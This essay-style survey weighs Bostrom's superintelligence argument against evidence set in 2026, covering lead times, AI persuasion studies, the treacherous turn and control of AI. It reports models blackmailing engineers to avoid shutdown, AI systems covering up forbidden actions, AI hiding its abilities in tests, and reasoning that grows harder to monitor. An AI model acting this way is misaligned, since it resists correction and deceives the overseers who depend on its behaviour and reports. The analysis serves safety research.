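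A model can become far more useful with little change in its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, for the same reason, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it.

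Even if the break is real, feedback from AI research may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. On this account, the gains came from a stock of delayed improvements, much like one of Bostrom's overhangs, and progress should slow when it runs out. The loss data also break from their earlier trend while two broader measures of capability don't. METR's tentative explanation, according to the Swedish site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

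The loss data don't help in comparing rivals, because Anthropic splits its text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This gives Anthropic's models a lower perplexity per token even if they predict the text equally well (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The share of research shows who leads the work, benchmark scores show which tests a model passes, and loss shows how well it predicts text, but none of the three measures intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

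Forecasters therefore draw very different conclusions from the same year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. A late date would give followers more time to prepare, but the eventual takeoff could still be fast.

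### What rivals do about a short lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that even a lead of months could be decisive, because he expected automated researchers to make about a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. To illustrate the military effect, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He wanted the United States to protect its AI secrets far better, and thought a comfortable lead would also let it slow down at the most dangerous moments.

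At ten times the old pace, a seven-month lead equals about six years of progress at the old pace. For it to equal even 20 years, progress would have to be 34 times as fast as before, in weapons as well as algorithms. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a seven-month lead equals 14 months. Aschenbrenner's conclusion is therefore about what might happen after AI has automated research, and the lags of 2026 don't yet support it.

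A follower might also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a deterrence proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it feared the rival was seeking dominance, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres.

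Such a state must notice the danger in time. In Box 4, most of the gap opens in the last month before the formula diverges. A rival could watch for unusually large training runs, but 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, a data centre may look much the same from outside before and after a breakthrough. A nervous government might then attack too late, or attack a project that had made no breakthrough.

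Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. A state races because it believes superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, but a rival that believes this too has a strong reason to attack before it loses. They also argue that racing leaves less time to make the system controllable, and that a government that won would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. They see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

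Their conclusion depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the technology is. A government that thinks the technology is easy to control and its own lead is safe might still prefer winning to restraint, but one that believes there is a serious risk of losing control has much less to gain from finishing seven months early.

The leading companies have begun to discuss restraint of this kind. Pachocki proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing his company's loss curve, but warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Developers held to a limit on loss could therefore keep improving their models in other ways. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*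 (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could game the measure. The leader would also risk losing its lead by stopping first. At its present pace, a follower seven months behind would reach the same limit seven months later, and would then overtake the leader unless it stopped there too.

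## Whether greater intelligence brings control

One project's lead, however long, brings control of the world only if a more intelligent system can turn its intelligence into power. Bostrom's critics doubt that it can, for different reasons. Some think "intelligence" covers several abilities that need not grow together. Others think that the growth of machine intelligence will stall, that intelligence matters less than Bostrom assumes, or that people can limit what a clever machine can do.

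### Three meanings of intelligence

James Fodor finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book. It is sometimes the ability to do most of the mental tasks that people can do, in Box 4 a single quantity that can double, and in the discussion of goals a skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Fodor thinks the argument works only because Bostrom switches between these meanings. An intelligence explosion requires the single quantity, because a growth equation has to describe something measurable that grows. The six superpowers require the full range of human abilities. A machine that pursues an absurd goal forever is most believable if it is only good at choosing means, because a machine with every human ability could also think about what is worth wanting.

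The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a similar charge. According to Häggström (2021), who has defended the AI risk argument, they think the orthogonality thesis is about a different kind of intelligence from the general intelligence in the argument's other premise.

Fodor's complaint about goals is weaker than his complaint about growth. Someone can follow arguments in moral philosophy, write well and charm strangers, and still want cruel things. A machine could likewise understand ethics and use that understanding only to predict people. On growth, several abilities could improve one another without adding up to a single number, as MIRI said in reply to Ernest Davis, but nothing guarantees that they will all improve. A machine might become excellent at AI research and stay poor at politics. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the usual scale from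 narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence for similar reasons. If a machine can improve at some tasks and not others, the evidence has to be examined one task at a time.

### Whether self-improvement would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that they would then improve themselves fast enough, for long enough, to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Fast growth often ends. A 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had, but it is now a little over eight billion.

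He expects good ideas to get harder to find, as fish do in a pond that people keep fishing. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining ideas easier to find. A single obstacle can also hold up a whole process, and mines, power stations and chip factories all take time to build. If nine-tenths of the steps become instantaneous and the rest stay as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast.

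Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

These points count against Box 4, where Bostrom assumes that constant effort doubled capacity every 18 months. According to the economists Thorstad cites, the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising, which on Bostrom's own model would not support even exponential growth.

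For hardware, that conclusion is too strong. If capacity doubled every two years, there were about 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, so each doubling needed about 14% more effort than the one before. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each unit of improvement, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the last. By his definition, recalcitrance fell, roughly as I^(−0.8) where he assumed I^(−1). If the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its capacity I, then

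dI/dt = I / I^(−0.8) = I^1.8,

which still goes to infinity in finite time. Diminishing returns as strong as those in the chip industry would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

Thorstad's case therefore rests mainly on his other reasons. Ord pointed out that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so whether progress in chess looks slow depends on the scale used. The argument from bottlenecks holds up best, though even if bottlenecks limited the speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress could happen in a year. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but this doesn't refute Thorstad, who denies only that fast growth will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis against such philosophical criticisms on theoretical and empirical grounds.

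If Thorstad is right, anyone who still expects a catastrophe has to show that much weaker systems could cause one. He points out that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably not end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so an AI with ordinary skill at hacking and fundraising would have to do something worse to cause such a catastrophe.

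### How much intelligence is worth

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace asks how much power an individual gets from being clever. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge that other people built up and from the institutions that coordinate them. She argues that a machine slightly cleverer than a person therefore shouldn't be expected to outdo a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help.

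Differences in intelligence between people also seem to bring only modest rewards. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than average. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but have not gained control over them.

Grace doubts that humans are too alike for such comparisons to show much. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which could be as much as the gap between an amateur and someone moving pieces at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. This slow progress also counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that a machine might cross the whole human range in a month.

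The chess figures can also support the other side of the argument. With a gap of 2,000 points, the weaker player should score about one point in 100,000 games. Skill almost entirely decides the result when both players start with the same pieces and each is trying to win. Salaries are a poor guide to such a contest, because most people at work are not trying to defeat one another. An attempt to take over the world would be a contest, so intelligence should matter more there than it does in a career. Unlike chess players, though, the two sides would start with unequal resources. People would have the armies, the money, the legal rights and each other's trust, and the machine would have to win these or do without them.

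Grace adds that some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and chaos may prevent even a perfect forecaster from predicting the weather much further ahead. She guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement in the tasks that matter, but says this isn't obvious. She also thinks AI should be compared with people who have the latest tools. An AI artist would have been far faster than a human illustrator in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who had an image generator.

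She concedes that machines may be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down, and at coordinating. So even if her point about the Stone Age is right, they may be at least as likely to outperform us, since a million copies of a model trained on the internet are much more like a society than a lone genius.

### Humans and apes

Many people who fear superintelligence reason from humanity's rise. As AI Impacts sets out the argument, humans dominate other species mainly because they think and coordinate better, so a new "species" that surpassed us at both would dominate us. Human and ape brains are built similarly, yet the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. If a small difference in brains can matter so much, a machine slightly beyond the human level might be far more powerful than the small difference suggests.

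The comparison with other apes answers the objection from salaries, because it shows that some differences in mind bring control even if the difference between two office workers does not. It is less convincing about small differences. Some of the changes that separated us from other apes may have made us better at communicating and passing on knowledge. Computers already copy information perfectly, so an AI would not gain this advantage by crossing the human level. If those changes also included a powerful new way of thinking, Grace sees no reason why AI researchers should find it just as their machines pass us.

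Humans also rose too slowly to fit Bostrom's story well. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees millions of years ago, and for most of that time they lived as one more kind of animal. And the apes did not build us. They could not test early humans, read their plans or turn them off, and they had no other humans working for them. The analogy supports the claim that a large enough gap in quality of intelligence would leave us helpless, but it provides little evidence about a system that thinks like a person, only much faster.

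### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines will become very capable, but deny that this amounts to power. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without taking control of it. A system's power depends not only on its capability, meaning what it can do in principle, but also on its money, machines and permissions, which people control. People can audit and monitor a system, build in circuit breakers that stop it, and limit its access to what a task requires.

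Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing AI methods, making useful products and adopting those products. They expect adoption to trail capability by decades where mistakes are dangerous, because laws and institutions change slowly. Their later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long chain of causes between an increase in capability and its effects on society, and says that the risks arise when people deploy AI.

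Slow adoption is a good reason to expect hospitals and courts to change gradually, but it applies much less to a laboratory that uses its newest model for its own research, because the laboratory needs no new law or customers to do so. *AI is not normal technology* agrees with much of what the essay says about benchmarks and slow adoption, but objects that the essay understates AI's impact.

People also have reasons to give up the limits. A company that checks every action of its AI agents saves less money than one that doesn't. A capable enough system could also try to persuade a guard or break into a network to get access that nobody meant to give it. Whether people can limit an AI's power therefore depends partly on how good it is at persuasion and hacking, two of the six tasks on Bostrom's list.

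### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at one of these tasks, persuading others to act against their own interests.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average shift in points compared with the control group.

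| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A typical career total of 10,000 conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
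| Debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Prizes of up to £1,000 gave the experts a reason to try hard. The AI also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers did. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus, talking with the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence a person, compared with 6.6 pence for talking with a canvasser.

Most of the AI's advantage came from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect very well, whether or not the claims were true, and people were bad at noticing which claims were false.

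*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, also fits the view that AI persuades mainly through facts, though it seems at first to conflict with the other study. An AI instructed to be brief weakened beliefs about as much as the standard version did, while writing 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226. But the brief AI still made almost 18 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI in the other study, though the two teams may not have counted claims in the same way. An AI that had to do without evidence did much worse.

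Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had disappeared. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

People in these experiments had also agreed to a conversation in which somebody tried to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question.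 The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

An AI that wanted to sway a whole electorate would first have to get people to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Campaigns and intelligence agencies can use these models, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside the laboratory. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so this lack of evidence is less reassuring about secret campaigns than about open ones.

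Averages may also be the wrong measure for Bostrom's scenario, where one willing accomplice could be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI talks to a million people and one in 100,000 agrees to help it. The AI would have ten helpers, even though the average effect on opinion would be too small to measure. In the two experiments, people changed their view of a policy or gave away pennies, which is far less serious than betraying an employer, so the prediction about persuading people against their own interests is still largely untested.

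### Hacking and research

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, which is some evidence about both hacking and technology research. An attacker would still have to turn such a weakness into a working break-in. Defenders could notice an intruder, cut off a machine and use similar models to find the weaknesses first. This fits Grace's point that an AI should be compared with people who have AI.

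Limits on an AI's access are safer when people also monitor what it does, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because a limit that relies on cryptography can fail without warning.

### Long-range strategy

Bostrom's takeover story depends most on skill at strategizing, and there is little evidence about it. The persuasion experiments are weak evidence because they lasted only minutes or weeks and researchers set the AI's goal. Codebreaking is also weak evidence, because a cipher has no interests and does not change when someone gets close to breaking it. The growing share of research that AI leads at Anthropic is at least some evidence about intelligence amplification.

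The eight-week experiment is the closest to a long campaign, and its effect was tiny. But the researchers chose the crude strategy it used, so the result doesn't rule out AI finding a better one.

A proper test would be slow and expensive. Suppose an AI could win 60% of six-month contests against a skilled human team. Researchers would need about 200 contests to have a good chance of distinguishing this from luck. They could run many at once, but each would need its own human team. The AI would also have a reason to lose if it hoped to hide its abilities, as the machine does in Bostrom's covert phase.

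Tadepalli considers the gap between checkable and "fuzzy" tasks the critical question about AI progress, and sees persuasion as a rare fuzzy task for which real-world evidence exists. If good laboratory results on fuzzy tasks often fail to carry over to the real world, we should be cautious about inferring political skill from mathematical skill. Part of Fodor's objection would then still hold, since the ability to improve AI might develop much faster than the ability to use power.

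### Which form these systems have

The clearest of these successes seems to come from speed, since the AI persuader lost its advantage when it had to write at human speed and length. Developers can also run many copies of a model, which gives it some of the strengths of a collective. *The super is in the equipment not the intelligence* argues that what leading researchers call superintelligence is the same kind of mind with better resources and faster execution.

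Numbers are especially useful when a computer can check the answer. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a chance of one in 1,000 of being right. Ten thousand independent attempts then have a chance of

1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995%

of producing at least one correct proof, and a proof-checking program will find it. Ten thousand political strategies of the same average quality would also contain about ten good ones, but nobody could tell which they were. Many copies should therefore help much more with mathematics than with politics.

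The best case for quality comes from the cryptographic weaknesses. Many specialists had presumably looked for flaws in systems that protect the internet, so a lack of working hours was probably not the only obstacle. Finding the central idea of an attack may be one of the tightly entangled problems that Bostrom thinks adding more minds can't solve. If no single attempt by a human-like mind could succeed, 10,000 attempts would fail too. The models' mathematical thinking may therefore be better than ours in some way, perhaps because a single model has read nearly the whole literature.

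This case is weaker if the central ideas came from people, and outsiders can't tell whether they did because the companies have kept their methods secret. It also shows at most a modest advantage, since people understand the weaknesses well enough to move to safer standards. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would have to surpass humans by at least as much as humans surpass chimpanzees, which can't follow any human proof.

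Hackenburg and colleagues have in effect shown how to separate the two explanations. Researchers could slow one copy of a model to human speed, give it the same hours as a human expert, and see whether it still did better than the expert. In persuasion, the model did not do better under these limits. A model that did better in mathematics under the same limits would have an advantage in quality.

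On present evidence, AI systems in 2026 have some of the strengths of speed and collective superintelligence, and perhaps a few of those of quality superintelligence in mathematics. They don't fully meet any of Bostrom's definitions, which all require much broader ability.

The type of superintelligence affects how easily a rival can close the capability gap. Speed and the number of systems depend on hardware, so a rival with as many chips and a similar model can match them. Quality would be harder to match.

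### Whether loyal parts work well together

If much of AI's strength comes from numbers, that strength depends heavily on how well the copies work together. Bostrom assumes that an AI's parts are perfectly loyal (p. 79), which removes conflicts of interest but does not guarantee that the parts work well as a team.

A team whose members want the same thing can still do badly if each expects another to check the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careful reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten. Ten equally skilled reviewers who each check only a tenth of the work, chosen independently at random, would together miss about 39% of the mistakes.

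A conspiracy of copies could have the same problem, since one unchecked mistake might expose the plan. A capable AI could presumably solve this by making one copy responsible for checking everything. Checking the plan itself would be harder, because the copies could not test it in full before carrying it out.

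## Whether there would be only one chance

The people who build an AI, like the conspiring copies, cannot fully test their work in advance, because they cannot safely find out how the AI behaves when it is able to take over the world. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (p. vii), Bostrom writes that it looks as if "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

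### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase combines three claims, and each could be true without the others. One is that failure would be irreversible. This requires the AI to be so far ahead of everyone who resists it, including any AIs on their side, that they cannot win back control. People could also lose control permanently but gradually, without such a gap. The possibility of an irreversible failure is not alarming if it is unlikely enough. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. If it contained a deadly poison, he would never learn from the mistake, but this is so unlikely that he needn't worry.

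The phrase also implies that the first system able to cause a catastrophe would be the last that people could correct. This requires a large gap between that system and the one before it. If capability rises in small steps, some system will probably be strong enough to do serious damage but too weak to win, and people could defeat it and learn from the attempt. If people also have AIs nearly as capable as the leading system, a system must be stronger to win, so more systems could try and fail first.

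The remaining claim is that lessons from weaker systems do not carry over to a system strong enough to rebel successfully. If they did, people could prepare for a single attempt by practising on weaker systems. Carlsmith points out that engineers landed people on the moon on the first try because they had worked in conditions similar enough to the real ones. The claim that lessons don't carry over doesn't depend on a large gap between systems, because a system only slightly stronger than its predecessor might behave differently if it is the first whose rebellion would succeed.

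Bostrom's main reason for expecting only one chance is what he calls the "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it, but it loses that reason once it is strong enough to stop them. We should therefore expect good behaviour in tests both from a safe AI and from a dangerous one that is clever enough to wait.

### Before and After

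Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares give the strongest recent version of the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish two periods. In the first, which they call Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, which they call After, AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Developers need methods that work in the second period but can test them only in the first.

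The book's online supplement, quoted in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, illustrates this with a colleague called Bob whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town. But the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up, so you would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army. Researchers who tried to read an AI's mind, or to deceive it into thinking that it could take over, would be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works. If the AI designed its own successors, the researchers would also need a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next.

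Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time without a realistic test, as the designers of space probes have to. But they think this takes a solid understanding of the system, and that AI researchers don't have one. They want governments to halt the development of advanced AI worldwide.

Their version needs a smaller gap between the leading project and its rivals than Bostrom's does, because it covers a set of superintelligences as well as a single one. A commenter in the same discussion complains that readers keep mistaking it for an argument about fast takeoffs or a single dominant AI. The commenter argues that people can learn from a failure they survive but not from one that kills them, even if AI progresses smoothly from causing the first kind to causing the second.

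### Many failures along the way

In his review *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, expresses a good deal of sympathy for the narrower claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence might arrive decades from now, after years of fairly powerful AI. By then researchers would be used to seeing their systems take unintended actions with noticeably bad consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that none of this changes the outcome, and Shlegeris says their book almost never discusses that assumption. He thinks the years before superintelligence offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

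*A non-review*, by an alignment researcher, extends the story of Bob. In reality there would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last. They would start as interns, become managers and perhaps run a real town and then a province before anyone made one a dictator. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly, although they were not yet perfect at anything else. If the story ended badly, the author expects it would be because people had "many shots and missed them all".

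A treacherous turn could come without warning on this path only if an early model wanted nothing except to take over the world and was willing to let a later model do it. The author finds that combination unlikely. A model that expects a differently trained successor to replace it might do better to act early. A commenter observes that it might try even with a 10% chance of success, and a failed attempt would serve as a warning. A model that regarded its successors as itself would have less reason to hurry. Hao and Ho trained models to regard an identical system as themselves, but did not test this with successors that had different goals.

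The philosopher William MacAskill, who has put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%, is more optimistic than Shlegeris but broadly shares his outlook. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he recommends trying many partial remedies at once, including ways to slow down an intelligence explosion. He asks how anyone can be confident that all current safety work will be insufficient, even with help from roughly human-level AIs and extra time gained by controlling untrusted AIs or making deals with them. Another commenter asks why anyone should be confident that this work will be sufficient.

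Both questions are fair, but they challenge different conclusions. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain has to show that all these measures would fail, while anyone who thinks it is safe to go ahead has to show that enough of them would work. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book critically in *More Was Possible*, takes a position between these two. In a reply under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she agrees that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but says the book has not shown that no current plan could work.

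If MacAskill's own forecast is right, people would have limited opportunity to learn from failures. His best guess is that fully automated AI research would fit three to five years of progress into one year, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance to a much larger explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he cites for his views, warns that such a pace would leave no time for slow trial and error. If a laboratory needed six months to diagnose and fix a failure, AI would have advanced in that time by as much as it previously did in one and a half to two and a half years.

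### Why a gradual approach still has a first attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders answer that, however gradually AI improves, some system will be the first that could take over if it tried. Developers can improve their monitoring each time they catch a weaker system scheming, but they can't test whether it works on a system capable of taking over until they have one. If the monitoring fails then, nobody will be able to improve it and try again.

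A sceptic in the discussion under *A non-review* replies that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions alone do not make failure likely, and somebody has to show that the difference matters. The defenders' reason for thinking it does is that an AI with hidden goals, unlike an ordinary machine, gains by behaving differently once it can win. This reason applies only if the AI has hidden goals, and the sceptics think developers could learn a lot about whether it does from earlier systems. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether hidden goals would become apparent before an AI was likely to succeed by acting on them.

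Carlsmith adds that it matters whether a single AI or a group could make the attempt. He thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI is ever able to take over, and that they can plausibly succeed. Keeping a group of AIs from being able to take over together would be harder. People may need powerful AIs to guard against other powerful AIs, and all of these AIs might be strong enough to take over if they cooperated. People could make this less likely by using tools that are not agents, or by denying the AIs private ways to communicate. AIs could also disempower people without cooperating, if many of them seized power within a few days of one another, perhaps during a war. If the same attempts were spread over many months, people would have more time to deal with each one.

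He also warns that people might not know when the first critical attempt was happening, and that others could follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers build ten systems in a row that could each take over, and that each independently has a 2% chance of trying. The chance that at least one tries is 18%. People would have to succeed all ten times, unless the earlier systems helped guard against the later ones.

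### How big the last step is

A small example can show how much depends on the number of systems that come before the dangerous one. Suppose that capability has to double D times before a system could take over the world, and that developers release n weaker systems on the way. If all the steps are equal, the last one is D / (n + 1) doublings. Suppose also that safety results have so far held over a range of r doublings. The size of the last step compared with that range is

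D / ((n + 1) × r).

The table uses invented values, D = 10 and r = 2. Its fourth column assumes that the last step is no different in kind from the earlier ones and that all n earlier releases behaved well. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next release fails is then 1 / (n + 2). The fifth column adds a separate 50% chance that being able to win changes how the system behaves.

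| Releases before the dangerous one | Last step, in doublings | Last step compared with the tested range | Chance of failure if the last step is like the others | Chance of failure if being able to win also matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 17% | 58% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 55% |
| 19 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5% | 52% |

If there has been only one earlier release, the last step goes far beyond anything developers have tested, and "one chance" is close to literally true. If there have been 19, the last step is only a quarter as large as the range over which their methods have already worked. The claim is therefore a matter of degree, with no threshold number of releases at which people gain more than one chance.

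The fifth column shows why this doesn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares. If being able to win changes the system's behaviour, the chance of failure stays above one half even after 19 earlier releases. But a system's chance of winning could rise gradually, say from 1% to 10% to 60% over three releases. An AI willing to gamble at 10% would probably fail, and people would learn from the attempt. All of that extra risk would stay hidden until the end only if the AIs waited for good odds.

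Assuming equal steps is also optimistic. In the version of Box 4 where the system improves only once every three months, the step to month 21 is about 1.9 doublings, just inside the tested range of two. The next step is about 7.1 doublings, so a developer whose methods had worked on every earlier version would be using them far outside that range. The claim that people have only one chance is therefore much stronger for a fast takeoff than for a slow one.

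The range might end abruptly. According to *Returning to ARC*, even people optimistic about monitoring and control typically expect these methods to break down once humans can no longer recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and different methods may well fail together, which weakens the case for relying on many partial remedies. If three safeguards each had a 20% chance of failing, all three would fail in 0.8% of cases if their failures were independent, but in 20% of cases if they always failed together.

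### What alignment training carries over

Anthropic has already had one small failure of this kind. Nearly all the safety training for its Claude 4 models used ordinary conversations, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat. When researchers gave the models tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this happened mainly because the safety training had not covered this kind of use.

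Researchers compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to misbehave less. The model originally misbehaved 22% of the time in three scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations only reduced this to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

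Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked equally well even though they looked much less like the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios that resemble a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Developers who respond to each visible failure this way could lose the warnings that the gradual view depends on.

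Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of adding an intermediate stage of training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and the kind of documents it was trained on made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the benefits of their documents and stories survived later training. The two companies used different models and documents, so how far alignment carries over seems to depend a good deal on the method. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

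These experiments mostly measure transfer from one situation to another at roughly the same level of capability. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI really could go rogue and succeed. None of the scenarios in these tests was dangerous in that sense, because a model that blackmails a fictional engineer gains nothing. The results therefore help to estimate the range r in the example, but they provide very little evidence about the 50% in the table's last column. This may be why Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, can think that most current language models are pretty well aligned and still be very worried about future ones, as he writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025).

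Informative failures are happening. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. His team now investigates why. Shlegeris and *A non-review* would both predict this, and it fits the strategy in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, which is to build and test safeguards so that developers can catch a misaligned model and correct course. But the strategy depends on noticing the failures. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So people may be getting more chances to learn from failures, but those failures may also be getting harder to notice.

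### Bostrom's position in 2026

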